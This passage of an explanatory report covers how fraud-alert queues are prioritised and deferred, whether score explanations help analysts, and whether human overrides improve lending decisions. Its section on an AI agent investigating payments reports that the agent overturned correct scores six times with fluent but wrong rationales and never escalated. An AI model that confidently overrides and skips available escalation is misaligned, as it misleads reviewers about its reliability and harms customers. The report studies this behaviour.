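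### Which alert to open first

So many alerts expired probably because of the order of the queue, not only because analysts were short of hours. The fixed rule produced enough work for five analysts, so four should have had time for about four-fifths of it, yet 59% of the alerts expired. In a backlog, an alert reviewed in turn reaches the analyst with only a few minutes left. If the payment settles while the analyst is still reading, the review achieves nothing, and the next alert is just as close to its deadline.

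Sorting alerts by time left helps a team whose payments have different deadlines, since an ordinary transfer can wait while somebody deals with an instant one. When every payment is held for the same length of time, it gives the same order as taking the oldest alert first. In a serious backlog, though, analysts should skip any alert they can't finish in time and open one they can.

Another option is to start with the payments that put the most money at risk. Multiplying the amount by the probability of fraud gives a rough ranking, but *FraudFox* (2026), which concerns online orders, calls this method "straightforward (but wrong)" because it leaves out the cost of the investigation and of annoying honest customers. Suppose each review uses £5 of staff time, and reviewing an honest payment costs another £20 on average in lost goodwill. If analysts catch every fraud they review, two payments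 might compare like this:

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Expected fraud loss | Expected gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 60% | £60 | £60 − £5 − £8 = £47 |
| £6,500 | 1% | £65 | £65 − £5 − £20 = £40 |

The ranking of alerts should reflect how likely an analyst is to recognise the fraud, as well as how much money is at risk. With the catch rates that *PixSim* assumes, reviewing a £1,000 account takeover saves £850 on average, compared with £550 for a £1,000 scam. Reviewing an account takeover can therefore be a better use of an analyst's time than reviewing a scam that puts slightly more money at risk.

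When a team can review only the top few hundred cases, a model's accuracy further down the list hardly matters. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) therefore argues for judging models by how well they pick and rank the cases that investigators will see. In *PixSim*, removing data about the receiving account's past payments raised the model's AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 but made it worse at ranking the most suspicious payments. As a result, the transfers that the system held or refused under the fixed rule accounted for 43% of the fraud value, down from 88%.

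Ranking alerts by value gives less protection to people who make small payments. On a busy day, analysts may not get to a suspicious £80 transfer at all, and fraudsters can learn to keep their thefts small. A bank could set aside some analyst time for low-value alerts, but this would let a few larger frauds through.

### Deferral: choosing who decides each case

Deferral means using a rule or model to choose which cases a person should decide instead of the machine. A threshold is a crude version because it uses only the machine's score. Researchers who work on "learning to defer" also estimate how likely a person is to get the case right, and they can do this separately for each analyst on a team.

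A system called DeCCaF, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, does this for fraud alerts while respecting each analyst's workload. For every alert $i$, the options $a$ are that the model approves, that the model refuses, or that a particular analyst decides. Let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if the system chooses option $a$ for alert $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat p_{i,a}$ be the estimated probability that this option leads to the right decision. The system chooses the assignments that minimise

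$$\sum_i \sum_a (1-\hat p_{i,a})\,A_{i,a}$$

subject to

$$\sum_a A_{i,a}=1 \text{ for every alert } i, \qquad \sum_i A_{i,j}=H_j \text{ for every analyst } j.$$

The first condition assigns each alert to exactly one decision-maker. The second assigns exactly $H_j$ alerts to analyst $j$, though a bank could make this a maximum. The training data give more weight to costly mistakes, such as missed fraud, so minimising the sum minimises the expected cost of errors.

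The system has to assign a whole batch of alerts together. For example, two analysts might each have time for one alert. Analyst A has a 95% chance of getting the first alert right and a 90% chance with the second, while analyst B's chances are 90% and 60%. If the system gives the first alert to A, who is most likely to get it right, B has to take the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving the first alert to B and the second to A raises it to 1.80. However, with a 30-minute deadline, the bank can't wait long to collect a batch.

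For each past case, DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision, that analyst's identity and the true outcome, whereas many earlier methods need a decision from every analyst. In the tests, it learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst and did worse with fewer. A supervisor can change the workloads $H_j$ from day to day without any retraining, for example when an analyst is ill.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF in six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, and report that it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It beat the main competing method in five of the six. In one typical scenario, a missed fraud cost as much as about 18 wrong refusals. In that scenario, the errors per 100 alerts cost as much as 4.6 missed frauds when the model decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF could not predict which analysts would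 be right, and it did no better than random assignment.

But the nine analysts in each test were synthetic. The researchers generated the analysts' mistakes with a formula that links the chance of an error to the details of the case and the model's score. The cases were synthetic bank account applications based on real ones. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) had earlier built a public dataset in the same way, with 50 synthetic analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, and others are more likely to refuse older applicants. The dataset has 300 test scenarios with varying workloads and absences. The team used synthetic analysts because they knew of only two real datasets with enough decisions by identifiable people, one about X-rays and the other about offensive tweets.

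Synthetic analysts are a reasonable way to compare methods, but they make the task easier because their errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Real analysts may differ from each other in less regular ways, or change their habits when fraud changes, and then the gain could be much smaller than 8.4%. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also points out that most deferral methods learn from a fixed set of past cases. Some recent work updates the deferral rule as results come in, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the pool of available people change, as it does between shifts.

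Analysts may have reason to dislike such a system. Alves and colleagues warn that it could send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose error rate would then rise through no fault of their own. If the bank judges analysts by their error rates, it could rank its best analyst among its worst. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

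### When analysts get tired

An analyst who spends 6.4 hours on six-minute reviews gets through 64 alerts in a shift. Most staffing calculations treat the last of these as if it got the same attention as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their model, called FALCON, a person's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines with the number of cases reviewed, $\rho$:

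$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{peak}}$ is the person's best accuracy and $w_{\text{base}}$ is the level it eventually falls to. $L$ is the number of cases in the session, $\bar\rho$ marks the point in the session where accuracy falls fastest, and $k$ sets how steeply it falls. In a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example settings gives an accuracy of about 92% after 20 reviews, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

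FALCON counts the cases the person has reviewed and learns when to send another. It may give a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the machine later in the day. The bank can set upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to people. In tests on four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate overall than four methods that ignore fatigue. Its lead was widest when people tired quickly and narrowest when they hardly tired.

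These tests also used simulated people, though one of the fatigue curves came from real radiologists. Their rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms in a row. Fraud reviews may tire people differently, since they involve varied evidence and sometimes a phone call. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions, so a bank couldn't use the model to test whether a 15-minute break would help as much as sending tired analysts fewer alerts.

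## What the operator sees, and whether explanations help

An analyst who opens an alert has a few minutes to read the screen and decide whether to let the payment through. The screen shows the payment details, usually the model's score, and sometimes an explanation of that score. Researchers have mostly found no benefit from these explanations in tests with professional fraud analysts, although seeing why a payment scored highly should in theory make a false alarm easier to recognise.

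### The review screen

Two experiments at a large online merchant show such a screen in detail. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first, and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which involved the same three professional analysts.

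The merchant's screen lists the billing and delivery addresses, the items in the order, the buyer's browser, device and approximate location, and the history of the card or customer account. The fraud score appears with these details, next to buttons for approving or declining the payment. The second experiment added a third button for escalating the payment to a senior analyst. A bank's screen for a transfer would show the payee and the receiving account instead of an order.

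The explanation lists the six inputs that moved the score most. Red marks an input that raised the score, and green marks one that lowered it. The software replaces the model's technical names with ordinary phrases and converts awkward units to more familiar ones, such as seconds to days.

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. The most common method, SHAP, divides the difference between a payment's score and the average score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

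Suppose a model uses only two inputs, whether the payee is new and whether it is late at night. A customer pays a new payee at 2 a.m., and the model gives a score of 40%. To find out what each input contributed, the method also needs the score when one or both inputs are left out. It gets this by filling the gap with values from other payments and averaging the results:

| Inputs taken from this payment | Average score |
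|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| New payee | 20% |
| Late at night | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

If SHAP adds the new payee first, the score rises by 10 points, and adding the late hour then raises it by 20. If it adds the hour first, the hour adds 4 points and the payee adds 26. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the payee gets (10 + 26) / 2 = 18 points and the hour gets (20 + 4) / 2 = 12. Together they account for the 30-point rise from 10% to 40%.

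For a set $F$ of $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the average score when only the inputs in $S$ come from this payment. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

A model with 280 inputs has about $10^{84}$ such sets, far too many to check one by one. A version called TreeSHAP gets exact answers quickly by using the structure of decision trees, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) calls it close to a default for one popular kind of fraud model. Speed is rarely an obstacle anyway. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a European bank's card-fraud model that must classify each transaction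 within 200 milliseconds, but staff don't need an explanation until the case reaches them.

An attribution explains the model's score, but it is not evidence of fraud. If the bank's records wrongly list a customer's old phone as a new device, the screen may show "new device" in red, which correctly explains a mistaken score. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* notes that overlapping inputs cause another problem. If a model uses both "new payee" and "first payment to this account", SHAP may split the credit between them, and both could drop out of the top six.

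The choice of method also affects which inputs an explanation lists. Jesus and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a payment, scores them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. TreeInterpreter adds up the changes in score at each branch as the payment passes through the model's trees. For the same payment and the same score, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had only 53% of their listed inputs in common, or about three of the six. Across all its explanations, LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of those appeared in 90% of cases.

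### Two experiments with the same analysts

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 past payments from the review band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 with only the payment data, then 200 with the score as well, and then 300 with each kind of explanation. With data alone, they were right 62% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. Adding the score cut the time to 44.6 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%.

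Explanations seem to reverse most of the harm done by showing the score, but the gain over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance, so this looks like modest support at most. Half the payments in the test were also fraudulent, compared with 15% in the real review band.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real share of fraud and 500 payments in each condition. They also changed the measure of success. Accuracy counts a missed $5 fraud the same as a missed $5,000 fraud, and counts either the same as a lost sale. Percent dollar regret (PDR) instead measures how much of the available revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant:

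$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,R_i+\alpha\,M_i\bigr]v_i}{\sum_i(1+\lambda)\,H_i\,v_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$, $H_i$ is 1 if it is honest, $R_i$ is 1 if it is honest and the analyst refuses it, and $M_i$ is 1 if it is a fraud that the analyst approves. The other symbols stand for the merchant's circumstances:

- $\lambda=3$, because a customer's later purchases are worth about three times the current one.
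- $\beta=0.5$, the chance of losing the sale after a wrong refusal. The data could not settle this, so the researchers treated both outcomes as equally likely.
- $\delta=0.1$, the chance that the customer never comes back.
- $\alpha=3$, the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of its value, including card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraudsters.

Approving an honest $100 payment is worth $400 to the merchant, refusing it loses $80 of that, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose the merchant receives 100 payments of $100, 15 of them fraudulent. The available revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. Approving everything costs 15 × $300 = $4,500, a PDR of 13%, and refusing everything costs 85 × $80 = $6,800, a PDR of 20%. A bank would need different weights, since it may have to refund a fraud victim and earns little from an honest customer's rent payment.

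The two experiments gave these results:

| What analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds | 2022 accuracy | 2022 seconds | 2022 PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
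| Data, score and random inputs | – | – | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | – | – | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In 2022, the score saved 28 seconds per payment without making decisions worse. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments. The share escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment.

Explanations took back some of the time saved and improved nothing. Excluding the escalation penalty, analysts spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score alone and 48 with SHAP. Ten extra seconds on each of the imaginary bank's 1,080 alerts would take three hours of staff time a day, or about half a shift.

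The last two rows of the table show placebo explanations. One kind named inputs chosen at random, and the other named facts that could not matter, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts did about as well with these as with real explanations, though they rated the placebos much lower. They were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone, but this extra confidence did not come with better decisions or fewer escalations.

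Three people at one merchant are weak evidence for a general rule, and each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The share of frauds caught would have had to change by roughly 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from explanations. However, analysts caught fewer frauds with real explanations (38% to 41%) than with the score (49%). Everyone also saw data first, then scores, then explanations, so some of the time saved with the score may have come from practice.

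### Why the results differ

The share of fraud explains part of the disagreement. Approving every payment gives 50% accuracy when half are fraudulent but 85% when 15% are, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition in 2022. Accuracy at the real rate rises mostly with the share of payments approved. The analysts approved 81% of payments with the score, up from 72% without it, which is why accuracy rose by nearly six points while PDR hardly moved.

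Reweighting the 2021 results to 15% fraud gives accuracy of about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations are now slightly ahead of data alone, but the score still seems to reduce accuracy, so the weighting can't fully explain the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix also affected how the analysts judged. People used to a queue with 15% fraud will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent, especially if every score is close to the middle. Chance may also have contributed, because the first experiment had only 200 payments in each condition without explanations.

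The second experiment deserves more weight because it is larger and closer to the actual job. It also suggests why the explanations did not help. The analysts seem to notice the same warning signs that the model uses, so an explanation mostly repeats what the analyst has already read. Every case in the review band is also there because the model could not classify it confidently, so the explanation is for a doubtful score.

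In interviews afterwards, one analyst said explanations were worth reading only if they kept making sense. Another ignored them when they didn't, and was faster as a result. The third checked each one against the data. Analysts would get feedback on their decisions at work but got none during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful.

### Newer evidence

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers more people, 37 in total, including professional analysts. They worked through 3,735 cases from five datasets in a production-grade fraud-detection system. Explanations based on Shapley values, which SHAP computes, again made people more confident without improving their performance. This could encourage automation bias, the habit of following a machine without checking it.

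Other kinds of explanation may do better. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that feature lists suit money laundering badly, because a large transfer is rarely suspicious except as part of a chain, such as one that moves money from several victims through four accounts to a single hub. They showed 24 professionals with experience of digital assets and compliance two suspicious cryptocurrency cases, each with a feature-based explanation and a written account that drew on expert knowledge of laundering patterns and on outside events. The professionals found the written account clearer, more useful and more trustworthy.

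But nobody measured whether they made better decisions with it, and the merchant's analysts also gave high ratings to explanations that did not help them. The written account differed from the list in style and content, so we can't tell from the ratings which difference mattered.

Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive text. It suggests first observing how people perform without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. For a fraud analyst, that information might be a link between two accounts that is hard to see from one payment's details.

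People also have to read an explanation for it to help. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked members of the public to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants made a first prediction, saw the software's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and explanation together. Even so, seeing the suggestion raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%.

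The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the software agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They spent longer when the software disagreed with them. Fraud analysts may read more carefully because they are experts and their jobs are at stake, but they also have dozens of alerts to get through.

### Explanations written by language models

Some banks now have a language model turn the attribution into sentences. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a live system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for customers who may be money mules. A model scores each customer on 280 inputs, and TreeSHAP picks the ten that mattered most. A language model then writes a list of warning signs, citing the inputs behind each one. Its instructions forbid it to mention anything else or to speculate.

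OCBC's analysts had found the usual SHAP charts slow to read and said the written explanations took less effort. The share of alerts they confirmed as mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Most of that improvement probably comes from the new scoring model, since the bank did not test the same alerts with and without the text. The analysts who read the text also decided which alerts counted as confirmed, so persuasive but wrong explanations could also have raised the confirmed share.

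A language model can also investigate a case itself. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested this in July on 60 simulated mobile-money payments, half of them fraudulent, that a conventional fraud model had given middling scores. For each one, an AI agent could look up the payment's details, its score with the five largest SHAP contributions, the links between the accounts involved, and the most similar known frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to classify the payment as fraud or not fraud, or escalate it, and write down its reasons.

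The agent was right in 39 cases, or 65.0%. Treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right in 43, or 71.7%. The agent departed from that rule eight times. It corrected a mistake twice and replaced a right answer with a wrong one six times, each time with a coherent written rationale.

In one of those errors, the agent cleared a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 into an account that had received money from nine different senders. The fraud model had scored the payment 0.677. The agent called this score its strongest evidence and said that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it judged the payment legitimate because the most similar legitimate example was closer than the most similar fraud. In all eight disagreements, the agent relied on this kind of comparison to clear a payment that the fraud model had scored above 0.5.

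Eight disagreements are too few to show that such agents generally do worse than a simple threshold. The agent also ran on Llama 3.3, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Like the 2021 experiment, the sample overrepresented fraud, since only about 0.2% of middling-score payments in the full data were fraudulent. At that rate, the two honest payments the agent cleared would represent far more payments than the six frauds it let through, and its overrides might be worthwhile if missed frauds cost little enough.

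The agent's written reasons were just as fluent when it was wrong, so an analyst could not have used their quality to decide which verdicts to trust. The record of what the agent looked up was more useful, because Sharma used it to find the faulty comparison behind all the disagreements. The agent never escalated a case, even though it could. Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule flagged two cases, both agent errors, but Sharma designed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

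### Can an explanation justify an override?

An explanation might give an operator a good reason to overturn a particular alert even if it does not improve average performance. Two papers from 2026 examine whether explanations can do this. Both pay close attention to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the explanation for a held payment of £5,100 might be that the bank would have approved it if the amount had been £4,900.

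Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this kind of information is weak evidence. An analyst might think two such similar payments deserve the same treatment. If so, the system got one of them wrong, but the error could be approving the smaller payment. Sometimes a sharp difference is also justified. A lender can refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

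Attributions have a similar weakness. Suppose LIME shows that being a customer for longer raises the fraud score, when an analyst would expect it to lower the score. Even if the analyst is right, this shows only that the model's estimates are off for some similar payments. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, and the estimate for this payment may still be accurate, or off by too little to change the decision.

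Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful because they set a lower standard. They ask only for evidence strong enough to make an organisation review a decision, not evidence strong enough to reverse it. A counterfactual can meet that standard if it shows that the decision depended on something it should not have. For example, a job applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white has grounds to demand a review, even if more experience would also have got him the interview.

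But finding the right counterfactual is hard. A system might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes to three such characteristics takes seven tests, and checking every combination for ten takes 1,023. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to reveal can also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be allowed to ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system.

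They also describe errors for which counterfactuals are a poor tool. In one example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it included that ratio, but she could see it directly if the bank showed her the record. In another, a model predicts that a vegan will suffer from chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He needs medical knowledge to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

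### What carries over to operators

Both papers are about people subject to automated decisions, and Huang and Grote exclude cases where a member of staff makes the final decision. An operator is instead reviewing a payment that an alert has already flagged, so evidence that only justifies a review adds little. The operator needs grounds for releasing or refusing the payment, which is the higher standard that Freiesleben and colleagues apply.

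The lower standard is still useful for challenging the model itself. If changing a customer's nationality would have prevented the hold, the operator should report the problem to whoever maintains the system, whether or not the payment is released. A counterfactual can also show which fact to check. If the system would have approved the payment from a familiar device, the operator has reason to check whether the device really is new.

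Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to rerun a model with corrected facts. Letting the public do this could expose trade secrets or other people's data, which is one reason Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions. The risk is smaller with a bank's own analysts. But an analyst could keep changing inputs until the score fell, so the bank should record each correction and require evidence for it.

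A bank can also show the operator whether equally good models agree. Suppose it trains 20 models using equally defensible choices, and 14 would block a payment while 6 would approve it. If blocking is the right decision given the known facts, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approving is right, 70% are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this payment wrong. This can warn the operator against relying on the score, but it doesn't show which decision is right. Disagreement will also be common in the review band, where many scores lie close to a threshold.

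Neither tool replaces a phone call, since the customer may know something that the bank's records don't show.

### What the screen should contain

The evidence favours a screen that puts facts first and keeps explanations of the score in the background:

- The payment's main facts in one window, with the source and date of each. The merchant's analysts asked for a layout that spared them scrolling, and dates make an outdated record easier to spot.
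- The score, and the rule or threshold that produced the alert.
- The time left, and what will happen to the payment if nobody decides.
- Facts that the model did not use, such as the customer's answers, an invoice, or links between the accounts involved.
- A way to correct a wrong entry and see the new score.
- A short attribution that opens on request, with each item linked to the data behind it. The analysts wanted to be able to check explanations, and to see how accurate similar ones had been in the past.

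If a language model has investigated the case, the screen should show the model's evidence before its verdict. A bank could also hide the score until the analyst has made a first judgment, as in the student experiment. This would make it easier to see whether the score changes analysts' minds, but it would take extra time, so it probably suits large payments or occasional checks better than the whole queue.

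No published experiment has tested this combination, so a bank should compare it with its current screen before adopting it. If analysts now catch 49% of the frauds they review, the bank would need about 390 frauds for each version of the screen to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 59%. The imaginary bank has 80 frauds among its daily alerts, so it could collect enough for both versions in about ten days from alerts its analysts already have to review. It would then have to wait for customers' complaints and investigations to show which decisions were right.

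## Whether overrides make decisions better

A good screen shows the operator the facts about a payment, but not how much doubt justifies refusing it. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When to release a payment

Let $q$ be the chance that a payment is fraudulent given everything the operator knows, $L$ the loss from releasing a fraud, and $H$ the harm from blocking a legitimate payment. Releasing the payment costs $qL$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-q)H$, so the operator should release it when

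$$qL<(1-q)H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q<\frac{H}{H+L}.$$

If a missed fraud would cost £2,000 and a wrong block £90, blocking a payment costs less on average than allowing it when the chance of fraud is above 90/2,090, or 4.3%. At the imaginary bank, 7.4% of alerts are for frauds. An analyst who knows only that the system flagged a payment should therefore block it, even though it is probably legitimate.

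A little evidence, such as a phone call to the customer, can change that. Suppose 95% of honest customers confirm their payments when the analyst calls. If the suspected fraud is an account takeover, the bank might get a confirmation in only 5% of fraud cases, when the thief has also taken over the phone number. A confirmation then cuts the chance of fraud from 7.4% to 0.4%, and the analyst should release the payment. If the suspected fraud is a scam, the deceived customer might confirm the payment 80% of the time. A confirmation then cuts the chance of fraud only to 6.3%, which is still too high to release the payment.

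When a model is sound and its threshold follows this rule, an override helps only if the operator has information that the model lacks, spots a pattern it missed in the bank's own data, or weighs the costs better than the bank did. For example, the bank may assume £90 of harm for every customer, but a tenant whose £2,000 deposit fails to arrive may lose a flat. If that would cost the tenant £1,000, the limit rises to 33%. An analyst hurrying to clear the queue, however, may weigh the costs worse than the bank did.

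Good overrides also have to outweigh bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of people working with AI must count both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Suppose the imaginary bank refuses all 1,080 flagged payments unless an analyst releases them. With the accuracy that *PixSim* assumes for scams, analysts would release 970 of the 1,000 honest payments and 36 of the 80 frauds. This would spare honest customers £87,300 of harm but let through £72,000 of fraud, a gain of £15,300 a day before staff costs. If all the frauds were account takeovers, which the simulation assumes are easier to recognise, analysts would release only 12 and the gain would be £63,300. But if they released more than about 55% of the frauds, the bank would do better to refuse every flagged payment.

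### What happened when people could overrule a model

The best field evidence comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a study of 428 companies that lend to their business customers by letting them pay later. The lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a credit-information firm whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the lenders a slider for adjusting each limit and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The rest kept the old screen, and neither group knew about the experiment.

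Lenders with the slider departed from the recommended limits 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue dropped by 13% more than in the control group.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. When many lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. However, their total orders grew by 68% more than the control group's, so their overrides may have been deliberate risks to win sales rather than mistakes.

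The control group could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It also provides no evidence about results beyond two months. Costello and colleagues had to infer each adjustment from the amount the lender lent, because Credit2B's system didn't save the slider settings.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of errors. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

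Evaluators were best at judging when to disagree with the algorithm if its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent, so they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators whose way of judging differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but this difference did not itself improve decisions.

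These results are more favorable to explanations than those of the fraud-analyst experiments. One possible reason is that an explanation is of little use to someone who has nothing to check it against. In a field experiment that Lu and Zhang (2025) describe in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang think the combination made people reconsider their judgments and notice connections in the data that they had overlooked.

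Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a Chinese company lending to small businesses. An AI model first recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then met the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the approved loans.

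The average loan earned CNY 13,153, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 on the AI's terms. But for about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit. The table shows how the officers' contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent, differed between loans with and without certain features.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
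| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer approved it around a public holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents that the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
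| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers seem to have improved decisions most when they learned something in conversation that the AI's 20,000 variables did not include. They did worst with borrowers who had several loans, where the decision depended on combining many recorded facts. This fits Liu's (2020) earlier study of small-business lending, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, in which a machine-learning model handled recorded facts much better than loan officers did.

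The profit comparison is less secure, because nobody made the loans on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate on those terms. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. If an officer doubles a loan and the extra debt makes the borrower default, the calculation counts the smaller loan as a default too, which hides the most harmful overrides. The data also exclude applications that officers rejected. Liu expects this to exaggerate the value of what officers learn in meetings, since officers may approve only applicants they hear good things about.

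Another assumption is that people borrow in proportion to their credit limit. On average, officers set limits 27% higher than the AI did but earned only 9% more profit. Much of their apparent contribution may therefore come from lending more rather than from judging borrowers better.

Bankers did not improve on an AI's loan assessments when they had only the same information as the AI. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to assess personal loans as investments for customers. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and never spoke to the borrower. Each banker judged ten loans alone, then saw the AI's risk rating for each loan and made a final recommendation. They could earn €10 for a correct answer. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less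 accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.23$).

In the second part of the experiment, customers were nevertheless 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but did not make them think it was better. If customers react the same way when a bank refuses a payment, telling them that a person reviewed it could make a wrong decision harder to challenge.

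Some evidence suggests that reviewers can add information without learning new facts. LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly chose some borrowers for human verification after its algorithm had set their interest rates. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that reviewers raised the rates. The increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. A higher rate can itself cause a default, but Woo and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had mainly spotted extra risk. They also suspect that some of the increases were just caution. A fraud analyst could likewise be good at sensing which payments are risky and still refuse too many of them.

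### Trusting the machine too much or too little

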